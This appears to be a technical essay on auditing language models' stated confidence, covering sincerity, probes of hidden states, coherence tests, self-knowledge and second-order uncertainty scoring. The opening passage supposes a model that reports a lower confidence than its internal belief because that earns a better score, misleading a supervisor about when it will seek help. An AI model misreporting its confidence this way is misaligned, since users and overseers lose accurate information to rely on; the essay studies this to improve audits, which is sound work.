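Suppose a model's internal state gives each of its answers a 90% chance of being right, but only 60% are right and the model states 60% every time. Its average Brier score is 0.24. If it had sincerely reported 90%, it would have scored 0.33. Lower Brier scores are better, so the insincere report gets the better score.

The argument that a score can't test sincerity has two premises: the auditor computes the score only from the stated probability and the grade, and models with different internal states can produce the same statements and grades. If both are true, the auditor can't use scores to tell such models apart, however many answers are graded.

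This conclusion doesn't hold if the auditor already knows the model's belief, or knows that the model is trying to minimise its expected loss. Given its 90% belief, the model in the example expects a loss of 0.09 if it says 90% and 0.18 if it says 60%, so a model with that aim would have said 90%. But a good score isn't evidence that a model has this aim. Neither is past training on the score, because such training can favour accurate statements whether or not they match an internal state.

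For questions like those in the audit, users only need the stated confidence to be accurate. A doctor deciding whether to check a model's answer is better served by an accurate 60% than by a sincere 90%. But that accuracy depends on a learned correction from 90% to 60%, which could mislead users on a new kind of question where the internal 90% is right. Sincerity also matters when the model acts as an agent. If its decisions follow its internal 90%, a supervisor who is told "60%" may expect it to ask for help when it won't.

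Faithfulness is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its internal uncertainty. Testing it requires measuring that internal uncertainty, but Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, point out that uncertainty has no ground truth, so researchers judge measures of it against something else, usually correctness. Every test of faithfulness therefore relies on a proxy for the model's internal uncertainty.

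### Repeated answers and token probabilities

Auditors often estimate a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and measuring how often its answers agree. If the model gives the same answer on nine attempts out of ten, they take its internal confidence in that answer to be 90%. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it assumes that the frequency of an answer equals the model's degree of belief in it.

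Agreement among a model's repeated answers can't measure its belief at every temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast news events. As they raised it from 0.2 to about 1.6, the share of attempts that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% and stated confidence near 50%. If agreement measured belief, the model's beliefs would have weakened by about half, even though temperature changes nothing the model has learned. An auditor who compared stated confidence with agreement would have called the same confidence too low at the lowest temperature and too high at the highest.

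Repeated answers can also share a mistake. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models from different families 100 trivia questions and compared each answer with three more attempts. All three attempts supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement between attempts did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the two models, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement.

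Token probabilities can be used without sampling, but using them assumes that the probability of writing an answer is the probability that it is right. This assumption fails for free text, because a model that puts all its probability on one amount can still split it between "10 cents" and "$0.10". The assumption is more plausible for multiple-choice questions, where each option has one letter.

According to *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), asking a model to report these probabilities does not by itself make its stated confidence follow them. Changing the prompt's tone can also raise stated confidence without improving its agreement with the probabilities.

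Proxies for a model's internal confidence also give conflicting results. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with a judge model's ratings of how decisive the wording was at each step of a model's written reasoning. For a small DeepSeek-R1 model on olympiad mathematics, decisiveness averaged 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Internal confidence was 0.73 by resampling, 0.76 by a measure that uses hidden states, and 0.91 by token probabilities. The wording was therefore too decisive by the first two measures and not decisive enough by the third.

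Some of this disagreement comes only from how the token measure is scaled. The measure has no natural upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap it at 1. A different divisor would have given a different average. It is safer to check whether stated and internal confidence rise and fall together across answers than to compare their averages.

Comparing a model's stated confidence with its internal confidence is not useful if either one hardly varies. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of six models on identifying an author's age, DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5. Claude Fable 5's averaged 68, with a standard deviation of 7, and had a correlation of only 0.12 with correctness. Stated confidence was much more useful for identifying the model than for predicting whether its answer was correct.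 If internal confidence is nearly constant too, the average gap between stated and internal confidence can be small even though the stated number provides no information about the individual answer.

A model may not use words such as "probably" as people do. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) defined the confidence expressed by each phrase, such as "I think", separately for each of 13 models. They averaged the agreement among repeated answers over all the sentences in which the model used the phrase. Within one task, this average predicted the agreement for new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. When they applied it to a different task, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

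The ranking of phrases from least to most confident appeared more stable across tasks, but much of that stability came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, so a phrase like "I think" has no fixed meaning even for a single model.

### Probes of hidden states

An auditor with access to the model's activations can train a probe on them. Sarfati and colleagues did this in their main experiment, published in July 2026, training probes to predict whether a forecast would turn out right. The table compares these probes with the models' stated confidences on new questions. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers when cases are grouped into bins by confidence.

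| Model | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The forecasting model, unlike the probe, was overconfident when its stated confidence was high. Its forecasts at 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time. Its low stated confidences were nearly accurate.

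The probe's better calibration may come mostly from how it was fitted, so it doesn't show that the model had a better estimate internally than the one it stated. Sarfati and colleagues fitted the probe to the outcomes of past forecasts, which puts its output on roughly the right scale, but left the stated confidences uncorrected. For Eternis-Forecaster, the two separated right forecasts from wrong ones equally well, so fitting a curve from the stated confidences to the same outcomes might have removed most of the difference in calibration. In a separate test on competition mathematics, with a model trained to state calibrated confidences, they did correct the stated confidences this way. The corrected confidences had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe was still the best at separating right answers from wrong ones.

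In the opening example, a probe trained on correctness would learn that the model's answers are right 60% of the time and would output 60%. This matches the model's stated confidence, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model was sincere. Such a probe measures what someone with a record of outcomes can predict from the hidden states, which may differ from what the model itself believes.

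Changing the evidence tests more directly whether the stated probability and the internal signal are connected. Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article from the prompt, or added a misleading one, and recorded how far the stated probability and the probe's output moved. Across 1,792 such changes, the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time, and the sizes of their shifts had a rank correlation of 0.57. Shifts in stated probability were much less closely related to changes in the model's written reasoning (0.22, measured only on removed articles). The stated probability is therefore related to the model's internal state, though both could be responding separately to the same articles.

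The timing of the probe reading also matters. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied eight models' ratings of their emotional states, such as wellbeing. Asking for a rating shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much. Where ratings and readings were clearly related, readings taken after the question explained 13.6% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 2.0% for readings taken before it. If confidence behaves the same way, reading the probe after the question will make the report seem to match the model's earlier state more closely than it does. The auditor should therefore read the probe before asking.

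### Why stated confidence and internal signals diverge

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain good information about their accuracy but don't use it when they state a confidence. They ran small models from three families on mathematics, trivia and general knowledge. In one model, a probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the model's success rate over 50 attempts, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence.

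Each probe uses a weighted combination of activations, and the weights define a direction in activation space. Miao and Ungar compared the direction that predicts accuracy with the one that predicts stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.04 in every layer.

Two probes can have perpendicular directions and still read related signals. Suppose two groups of activations always rise and fall together. A probe that reads only the first group and a probe that reads only the second have a cosine similarity of 0, yet they give the same output on every question. An auditor should therefore check the correlation between the probes' outputs as well as their cosine similarity.

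Miao and Ungar's experiments that changed the activations give stronger evidence about what produces the stated confidence. When they added the confidence direction to a Mistral model's activations, its average stated confidence on mathematics questions rose from 65% to 99%. When they subtracted it, the average fell to 23%. They then built a system that pushes the stated confidence towards the accuracy probe's forecast, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Such a system states the probe's forecast, so its good calibration doesn't show whether the original model's stated confidence reflected its internal state.

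The divergence also depended on whether the model solved the problem in the same reply as it rated its confidence. When a model only rated its confidence, the direction separating high from low confidence was partly aligned with the one separating high from low accuracy, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it also solved the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. An auditor could test for this effect by asking for the confidence in a separate request.

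The stated number may instead reflect an internal state other than the one the auditor asked about. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When models rated their confidence on a labelled scale, AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the choice than for correctness, across four models and two sets of questions. For token probabilities, the difference was close to zero in most cases.

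Part of this pattern would appear even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model kept an answer only when its confidence was above 70%, and always kept it then, confidence would predict the choice perfectly but would predict correctness only as well as the model could estimate it. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the later choice, but it predicted correctness at close to chance.

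In two Gemma models, the activations just after the answer contained information about whether the model would later withdraw it, before any mention of a chance to do so. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is better understood as readiness to stand behind an answer. On this reading, a model that says "80%" isn't being insincere, but the number reflects that readiness rather than the probability that the answer is correct.

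### Coherence tests

An auditor can also check a model's confidences against each other. Suppose a model gives 90% to one answer and 80% to another when only one of them can be right. The probabilities of two such answers can't add up to more than 100%, so no coherent set of beliefs fits both numbers. Someone who paid 90 cents and 80 cents for tickets that each pay a dollar if their answer is right would lose at least 70 cents. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, July 2026) turns such rules into tests.

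In one test, a Qwen model answered each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times and stated its confidence after each answer. The confidences for different answers to the same question should add up to 1. On average, the sum differed from 1 by about 5, because the model was nearly certain of each of several conflicting answers. This test uses the stated confidences directly, so it needs no assumption about what repeated answers measure.

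In another test, Matta and colleagues asked the model two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where this chemist was born?", then told it the country and asked only for the capital. The shorter question should be easier, so they expected confidence to stay the same or rise, but it fell on 31.0% of the questions.

For that figure, Matta and colleagues measured confidence as the share of 16 attempts that gave the most common answer, not as the model's stated confidence. With scores taken from the model's output, such as stated confidence, the rate was only 4.9%, but those scores were nearly all at the extremes, which left little room for a fall.

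The 31% is evidence about the model's beliefs only if its sampling frequencies equal those beliefs, an assumption that Matta and colleagues state. They say a violation could occur because the beliefs are incoherent or because the frequencies don't match them, and they argue that in either case users can't treat the frequencies as coherent probabilities. The temperature experiment suggests that a mismatch is a real possibility.

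A coherent forecaster can also fail this test. Suppose it is 95% sure that the chemist was born in France and therefore gives Paris with about 95% confidence. It then learns that the chemist was born in Kazakhstan, and it is only 60% sure of that country's capital. Its confidence has fallen because the information was surprising, which is consistent with the rules of probability. The test is therefore fair only when the model already had the first step right.

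Some falls can also occur by chance. If the most common answer has a true frequency of 80% on both questions, its share in 16 attempts at each will be higher for the longer question about 41% of the time. A rate that counts every fall, however small, should therefore be compared with the rate expected by chance. Matta and colleagues describe many of the falls as substantial. In five other models the rate ranged from 14% to 40%, but the published standard errors imply only about 14 to 40 questions per model.

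Passing every coherence test wouldn't show that a model's stated confidence is sincere either. The model in the opening example could report a 60% chance that its answer is right and a 40% chance that it is wrong, which is coherent even though neither number matches its internal confidence.

### Whether the report uses privileged self-knowledge

A model might state low confidence about an obscure medieval battle simply because language models often get such questions wrong. Anyone could make the same prediction without access to the model. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue for defining introspection as a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same or less computation. In their analogy, a person wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone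 else used on them, and correctly reports a fever without having learned of it by introspection.

Song and colleagues tested whether models' self-reports reflect their internal state by having four models write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature setting was high or low. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it from the same text.

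The same comparison works for correctness.

1. Record which questions the target model answers correctly.
2. Train a probe to predict those grades from the target model's hidden states as it reads each question.
3. Train another probe to predict the same grades from a different model's hidden states as it reads the same questions.
4. Compare the two probes on new questions.

If the target's own hidden states predict its success better than the other model's do, they contain information that the other model lacks. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this comparison with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found no consistent advantage for a model's own hidden states on the full sets of questions.

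Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding the advantage of using the target model's own hidden states. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that perfectly predicted the other model's success would be right about the target on about 80% of them, without any information specific to the target. They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The target's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions for all three models, but still had none on mathematics.

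Restricting the questions in this way handicaps the outside probe, because anything it has learned about the other model's success now makes its predictions worse. But this handicap exists only if hidden states contain information specific to their own model's success, which is the claim under test. The difference between subjects is also plausible, because whether a model has memorised a fact depends on that model, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem can largely be judged from the problem itself.

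These results concern what a probe can extract from hidden states, so they don't show that a model's stated confidence uses the private information. A more direct test is to train one model to predict whether another's answers are correct. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) uses prompts that name a model, give a question and sometimes the answer, and ask whether the named model is right. Ashuach and colleagues report that predictors trained on the records of several models did about as well as predictors built for one model, which suggests that models have little privileged knowledge of their own correctness.

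*Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds the same for a related skill, predicting how a model's answer would change if the prompt changed. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about themselves and on data about the other, and each predicted the other's changes as well as the other model predicted its own. However, Song and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Binder and others in which larger models did show privileged access to their own behaviour after extra training.

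Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) showed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that classifiers with access only to the input could predict labels derived from a model's activations as well as the model itself could. Earlier researchers had taken the model's success at this task as a sign of introspection, but the input alone was enough to achieve it. They also argue that privileged access to internal states isn't enough for introspection, because a fixed rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity crossed a threshold. In their view, introspection requires "second-order" computation, meaning representations of the model's own representations. These differ from second-order predictions, which are probabilities about probabilities.

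Privileged access is the more useful criterion for auditing confidence. If an outside model can predict the target model's mistakes as well as the target can, the auditor can use the outside model instead of relying on the target's self-report.

### Whether models act on the confidence they state

A model's decisions can also provide evidence about its confidence. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs λ points, and declining to answer earns nothing. Answering pays on average if the chance of being right is above

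λ/(1 + λ).

With a penalty of 4, the threshold for answering is 80%. If a model's stated confidence is 60% but its decisions follow an internal confidence of 90%, it will answer. If its decisions follow the stated 60%, it will decline. This test could expose the model in the opening example, provided it is trying to earn points.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test with penalties of up to 100 in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. The table shows selected results for penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. At these penalties, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 91%. The last two columns give scores adjusted for the size of the penalty, first for the model's own decisions and then for decisions that follow its stated confidence.

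| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Points, own decisions | Points, following stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The models kept answering nearly every question as the penalty for mistakes rose, and their stated confidence hardly changed. GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of about 50% and still answered when the penalty for a wrong answer was at least ten times the reward for a right one. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

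The share of decisions that fit the stated confidence does not measure honesty or accuracy. A model that always stated 100% confidence and always answered would be perfectly consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest share in the table but was also the most overconfident of the five models. Every inconsistency also counts equally toward the share, so answering at a stated 90% when the threshold is 91% counts as much as answering at 20%.

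Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from its internal confidence, and that its decisions about whether to answer might fit the internal confidence better. But answering at a penalty of 100 would be justified only if the models' internal confidence were above 99% on almost every question, and they were usually wrong on this test. It seems more likely that the models have a strong habit of answering, or that points described in a prompt have little influence on them.

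In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an extra option to abstain. The models abstained more often on questions where their confidence had been low. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as alternative explanations, such as the type of question. Stated confidence helped predict abstention even after controlling for token probabilities, although it predicted correctness less well than token probabilities did.

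To test whether a model's internal confidence signal influences its decision to abstain, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B. They computed the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding this difference made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it made the model abstain more often, so the signal influenced the decision.

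The two findings are compatible, because confidence can determine which questions a model declines even if the penalty has little effect on how many it declines. The prompts also differed. Kumaran and colleagues warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, whereas Wang and colleagues gave a numerical penalty and left the model to work out a confidence threshold from it. When Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold directly, the models followed it to varying degrees.

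An auditor should therefore test separately whether a model declines the right questions and whether it declines more of them when the penalty for mistakes rises. If it fails only the second test, the user can have a program decide whether to answer by comparing the model's stated confidence with the threshold. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, this raised GPT-5 nano's result from −0.69 to almost zero, mainly because the program declined nearly every question.

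## Scoring what a model says about its own lack of knowledge

Even a sincere and accurate confidence of 50% can leave out something the user needs to know. In the earlier example, two people both say 50% for heads, one after ten thousand tosses of the coin and the other without ever having seen it. A user deciding whether to pay for more tosses needs to know whether the 50% is based on many tosses or none.

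A second-order prediction, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability, can express the difference. Here, θ is the coin's chance of heads. For the well-tested coin, nearly all of the distribution is at θ = 0.5. For the unseen coin, a forecaster might spread it evenly from 0 to 1. Both distributions have an average of 0.5, but the standard deviation is close to 0 for the first and 0.29 for the second.

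Evidential deep learning trains neural networks to output such distributions directly. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of the field, likewise says that the distribution should centre on 0.5 for an ambiguous input and be flat for a model that is generally uncertain.

### Why one outcome per case is not enough

Suppose we toss each coin once. Let L(Q, y) be any loss for a second-order prediction Q when the toss gives y, where y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

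1. If the coin's chance of heads is θ, the expected loss of stating Q is θL(Q, 1) + (1 − θ)L(Q, 0).
2. A forecaster who is unsure of θ averages this over their belief. The expression is linear in θ, so the result is mL(Q, 1) + (1 − m)L(Q, 0), where m is the average of θ under the belief.
3. Two beliefs with the same m therefore give every possible statement the same expected loss. For both coins, it is ½L(Q, 1) + ½L(Q, 0).
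4. Under a strictly proper loss, "θ is exactly 0.5" would have to beat "θ could be anything" for a forecaster who believes the first, and lose to it for one who believes the second. Since both forecasters calculate the same expected losses, this is impossible.

The argument assumes nothing about the form of L, so it holds for any loss. It also holds for more coins, as long as each is tossed only once. With more than two possible outcomes, the average distribution takes the place of m. For example, one forecaster may know that tomorrow's mean temperature is 12 degrees and expect noise of variance 4. Another may be unsure of the mean, with a variance of 1 around 12, and expect noise of variance 3. If all these distributions are normal, both forecasters predict the same distribution for the reading, with mean 12 and variance 4. No loss on the reading can therefore reward each forecaster for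 reporting how much of that variance they attribute to noise and how much to uncertainty about the mean.

A loss can be proper without being strictly proper. One example is the Brier score of the average probability, (m − y)², where m is now the average under the stated Q. No statement has a lower expected loss than the honest one, but every other statement with the same average has the same expected loss.

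### Losses that reward false certainty

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman examined the losses that evidential networks actually use. One common choice draws a probability from the stated distribution, scores it with an ordinary loss, and averages over draws. With the Brier score, this gives

(m − y)² + variance of Q.

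The added variance penalises a forecaster for honestly admitting ignorance. Even for a forecaster who knows nothing about the coin, stating "exactly 0.5" has an expected loss of 0.25, while stating the flat distribution has an expected loss of 0.333. The statement with the lowest expected loss always has zero spread. Bengs and colleagues show that a learner who minimises such a loss on a record of tosses will assign full certainty to θ being equal to the observed share of heads, however short the record. After one toss that lands heads, the learner would assign full certainty to the coin always landing heads.

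Developers usually counter this with a penalty, λ times a measure of how far the stated distribution is from a flat one. For coin tosses and the logarithmic score, the best distribution to state is then a beta distribution with parameters 1 + h/λ and 1 + (1 − h)/λ, where h is the share of heads. For a given h, the stated uncertainty therefore depends on the chosen λ and not on the number of tosses. With h = 0.5, the stated standard deviation of θ is 0.049 for λ = 0.01 and 0.14 for λ = 0.1, whether there are a hundred tosses or a million.

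### What the published theorem proves

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) then looked for a result that covers all losses. They proved that, for classification, a loss is not even proper if it meets either of two conditions. One is that the loss is almost continuous and, for each outcome, is lower for one statement than for another exactly when the first statement gives that outcome a higher average probability.

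With two possible outcomes, this part of the theorem is false as published. The Brier score of the average probability m meets the condition, because (m − 1)² falls as m rises and m² falls as m drops, but this score is proper. The proof compares a statement that heads is impossible with a belief whose average probability of heads is q, and requires q to be below a certain bound. For this score the bound is q/2, so no positive q meets the requirement. The regression theorem has the same flaw, since the squared error of the overall mean meets that theorem's first condition and is also proper.

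Second-order scoring still fails despite the error, because the losses that the theorem doesn't cover don't depend on the spread and so give no reason to report it honestly. The four steps above rule out every strictly proper loss on single outcomes. The only exception is when no two distributions the forecaster can report have the same average, and then the forecaster can't express the difference between the two coins. This is a stronger conclusion than that of Bengs and colleagues, who write that their results "do not completely exclude existence" of a suitable loss.

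### Deep evidential regression

Amini and others introduced deep evidential regression in 2020 to do the same for numerical outcomes. For each input, the network outputs a mean γ and three positive numbers ν, α and β, which together describe a distribution over the mean and variance of a normal outcome. The method reports the expected noise variance, β/(α − 1), as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the unknown mean, β/(ν(α − 1)), as epistemic uncertainty.

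Averaging over the possible means and variances gives a Student t distribution for the outcome (bell-shaped, with heavier tails than the normal). The main part of the training loss is minus the logarithm of its density. But the t distribution has only three parameters and the network has four outputs, so different sets of outputs can give the same distribution. In this example, γ is 12 and α is 3 throughout.

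| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

All three rows get the same loss on every outcome, although the share of variance attributed to ignorance is a tenth in the first row and three quarters in the last.

A penalty proportional to |y − γ|(2ν + α) then breaks the tie, so the last of these rows has the lowest loss. The loss keeps falling as ν approaches zero, where the network would attribute all of the variance to ignorance, even with unlimited data and outcomes that were pure noise. In practice, training may stop well before that point, and the reported split then depends on where it stopped.

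Bengs and colleagues prove in the 2023 paper that this loss isn't proper. A forecaster who knew the mean and variance exactly would have to state an infinite ν, which would make the penalty infinite unless the outcome equaled the mean. The proof uses the theorem's second condition, so the flaw in the first condition doesn't affect it.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) studied a broad family of these methods for predicting categories, numbers and counts, and concluded that they do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. They also point out that many applications need only a ranking. For example, a model can flag unfamiliar inputs if it reports higher epistemic uncertainty for them than for familiar ones. An auditor can test this ranking directly, and can score the combined t distribution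 with the NLL or the CRPS. Neither test checks whether 0.4 or 3 is the right epistemic variance.

### Two outcomes for the same case

The impossibility argument depends on each case having one outcome. If the auditor can toss every coin twice, it no longer applies.

If every coin in a batch is fair, two tosses of the same coin will match half the time. If instead the coins' chances of heads are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two tosses will match two thirds of the time, because many coins strongly favour one side. Single tosses give 50% heads in both batches. About 36 coins, tossed twice each, are enough to put the two matching rates two standard errors apart.

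In general,

probability of two heads = m² + variance of θ,

so a forecast for the pair contains the second-order variance. It is also an ordinary forecast, of an event with four possible outcomes, and the logarithmic score is strictly proper for it. Treating the varied batch as fair coins adds 0.057 nats per pair to the expected loss.

This also solves a problem from the calibration checks. In the example by Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, a model always states 0.5 for an equal mix of 0.9 and 0.1 events, and an auditor can't detect the lost information, worth 0.16 of the Brier score, from single outcomes. With two independent outcomes per case, the auditor can measure it without a stronger reference model, because the event happens both times in 41% of cases, and 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16.

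Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, trained networks on such pairs. They reasoned that an expert gains nothing from copying, so they let the network see one answer while it predicts the other. Seeing one head should leave the forecast for a known fair coin at 50% but raise the forecast for the unseen coin to 67%. The second-order variance is the stated probability times this increase, or 0.5 × 0.167 = 0.083 for the unseen coin. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when it is "second-order calibrated", meaning that among inputs the model treats alike, the true probabilities have the average and variance that the model states.

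The test used small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, so the share of people choosing each label could stand in for its true probability. A harder version added classes and scrambled the centre of each picture. A good method's stated variance should equal its actual squared error.

| Method | Stated variance | Actual squared error | Stated variance, harder version | Actual squared error, harder version |
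|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pairs (better of two networks) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Treating all uncertainty as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its stated variance didn't change. The comparison is reasonably fair because the other methods trained on the same two labels per picture, with each label as a separate example.

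The method also works for text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about digits of π, such as "That's an even number". The model may give a statement a low probability because it is uncertain about the digit, or because the digit can be described in many ways. A copy of the statement gives the model information about what is true only in the first case, so the two can be separated by dividing the statement's probability without a copy in the input by its probability with one. In theory, the share of statements that are false is at most one minus this ratio. The observed error rate was usually slightly below this limit, but some ratios exceeded 1, which can't happen in a calibrated model, and a few reached about 10,000.

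### What more outcomes add

Pairs of tosses give only the average and variance of θ. They can't separate the evenly spread batch from one in which half the coins have θ = 0.21 and half have θ = 0.79, because the two batches have the same average and almost exactly the same variance. Four tosses per coin can separate them, because exactly two heads come up for 20% of the evenly spread coins and about 16.5% of the others. It takes roughly 500 coins for that difference to reach two standard errors.

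*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends this to any number of outcomes. With k independent outcomes per case, a model can learn the first k moments of the distribution of θ (the averages of θ, θ², and so on up to θᵏ). As k grows, its second-order predictions can approach the true mix of probabilities among the cases it treats alike. If the predictions match that mix, the model's stated aleatoric uncertainty is correct on average over those cases. This requires no assumption about how the data arise.

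The running example is a model that gives a 50% chance that a bone in an X-ray needs a cast. If the scans are ambiguous, two independent doctors will disagree on half of them. If each scan is clear but the model can't read it, the doctors will always agree.

The doctors have to be independent. If the second copies the first, they will agree on every scan, and an auditor would wrongly attribute all of the model's uncertainty to ignorance. Many outcomes, such as a patient's recovery or tomorrow's weather, also occur only once, a limitation that Ahdritz and colleagues call inherent to the task. A second doctor's opinion provides another outcome for a model that predicts doctors' opinions, but not for one that predicts whether the patient recovers.

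### Priors and ensembles

Without repeated outcomes, a forecaster can still calculate a second-order distribution by Bayes' rule, starting from a prior and using no second-order loss. The distribution narrows as evidence arrives. With a flat prior, five heads in ten tosses give θ a standard deviation of 0.14, and 5,000 heads in 10,000 give 0.005.

But the result depends on the prior. A forecaster who starts with a belief that coins are close to fair, equivalent to having seen about a hundred earlier tosses, has a standard deviation of 0.05 after the same ten tosses. Both forecasters predict 50% for the next toss. In both papers, Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning at this level has to be Bayesian, so the prior affects how much uncertainty the learner reports.

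With enough data, the prior matters less, provided the model can represent the true process. Ahdritz and colleagues note that this condition is often hard or impossible to test. Johnson and colleagues show what can happen when it fails, using a curve that combines slow and rapid changes. As data accumulated, a Bayesian method whose prior excluded the true curve became highly confident in a wrong answer, and so did an ensemble.

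Another approach uses the two parts into which every proper score splits, an entropy and a penalty for misstating the distribution. Fishkov and colleagues call the entropy the Bayes risk, which no forecaster can reduce, and the penalty the excess risk. For numerical predictions, they use the Bayes risk to measure aleatoric uncertainty and the excess risk to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also builds its measures on proper scores.

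The split is exact, but both parts depend on the unknown true distribution, so Fishkov and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble. Different ways of doing this can give different answers. For example, two networks might predict 11 and 13 degrees, each with a variance of 3. Under squared error, the average excess risk of one network measured against another drawn from the same ensemble is 2. If the prediction is instead the average of the two networks, the excess risk is 1. Both numbers measure disagreement within the ensemble, so if all its members make the same wrong prediction, both are 0. The propriety of the underlying score doesn't carry over to these estimates, and an auditor still needs repeated outcomes to check them.

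### A model's own success rate

Bengs and colleagues argue that the ideal data for scoring second-order predictions, observed probabilities, can't exist even in principle. Each input has only one true probability, and nobody observes it. A model's own behaviour is a special case, because an auditor can repeat a question under fixed settings and estimate the model's success rate on it, the share of attempts it gets right. With 1,000 independent attempts, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, and more attempts reduce it further.

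Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, formulate such a check. Before answering, the model states the probability q that it will answer correctly. The auditor then samples N answers, grades them, and uses a proper score to compare q with the share that are right. With squared error and a true success rate of θ, the expected loss is

(q − θ)² + θ(1 − θ)/N.

For one attempt, this is the ordinary Brier score. Suppose a model says 50% for every question. On some questions it is right half the time, while on others it is always right or always wrong, in equal numbers. With one attempt per question, the expected loss is 0.25 on both kinds. With 20 attempts, it falls to 0.0125 on the first kind and stays at 0.25 on the second, so the auditor can see that the model doesn't know which questions of the second kind it can answer.

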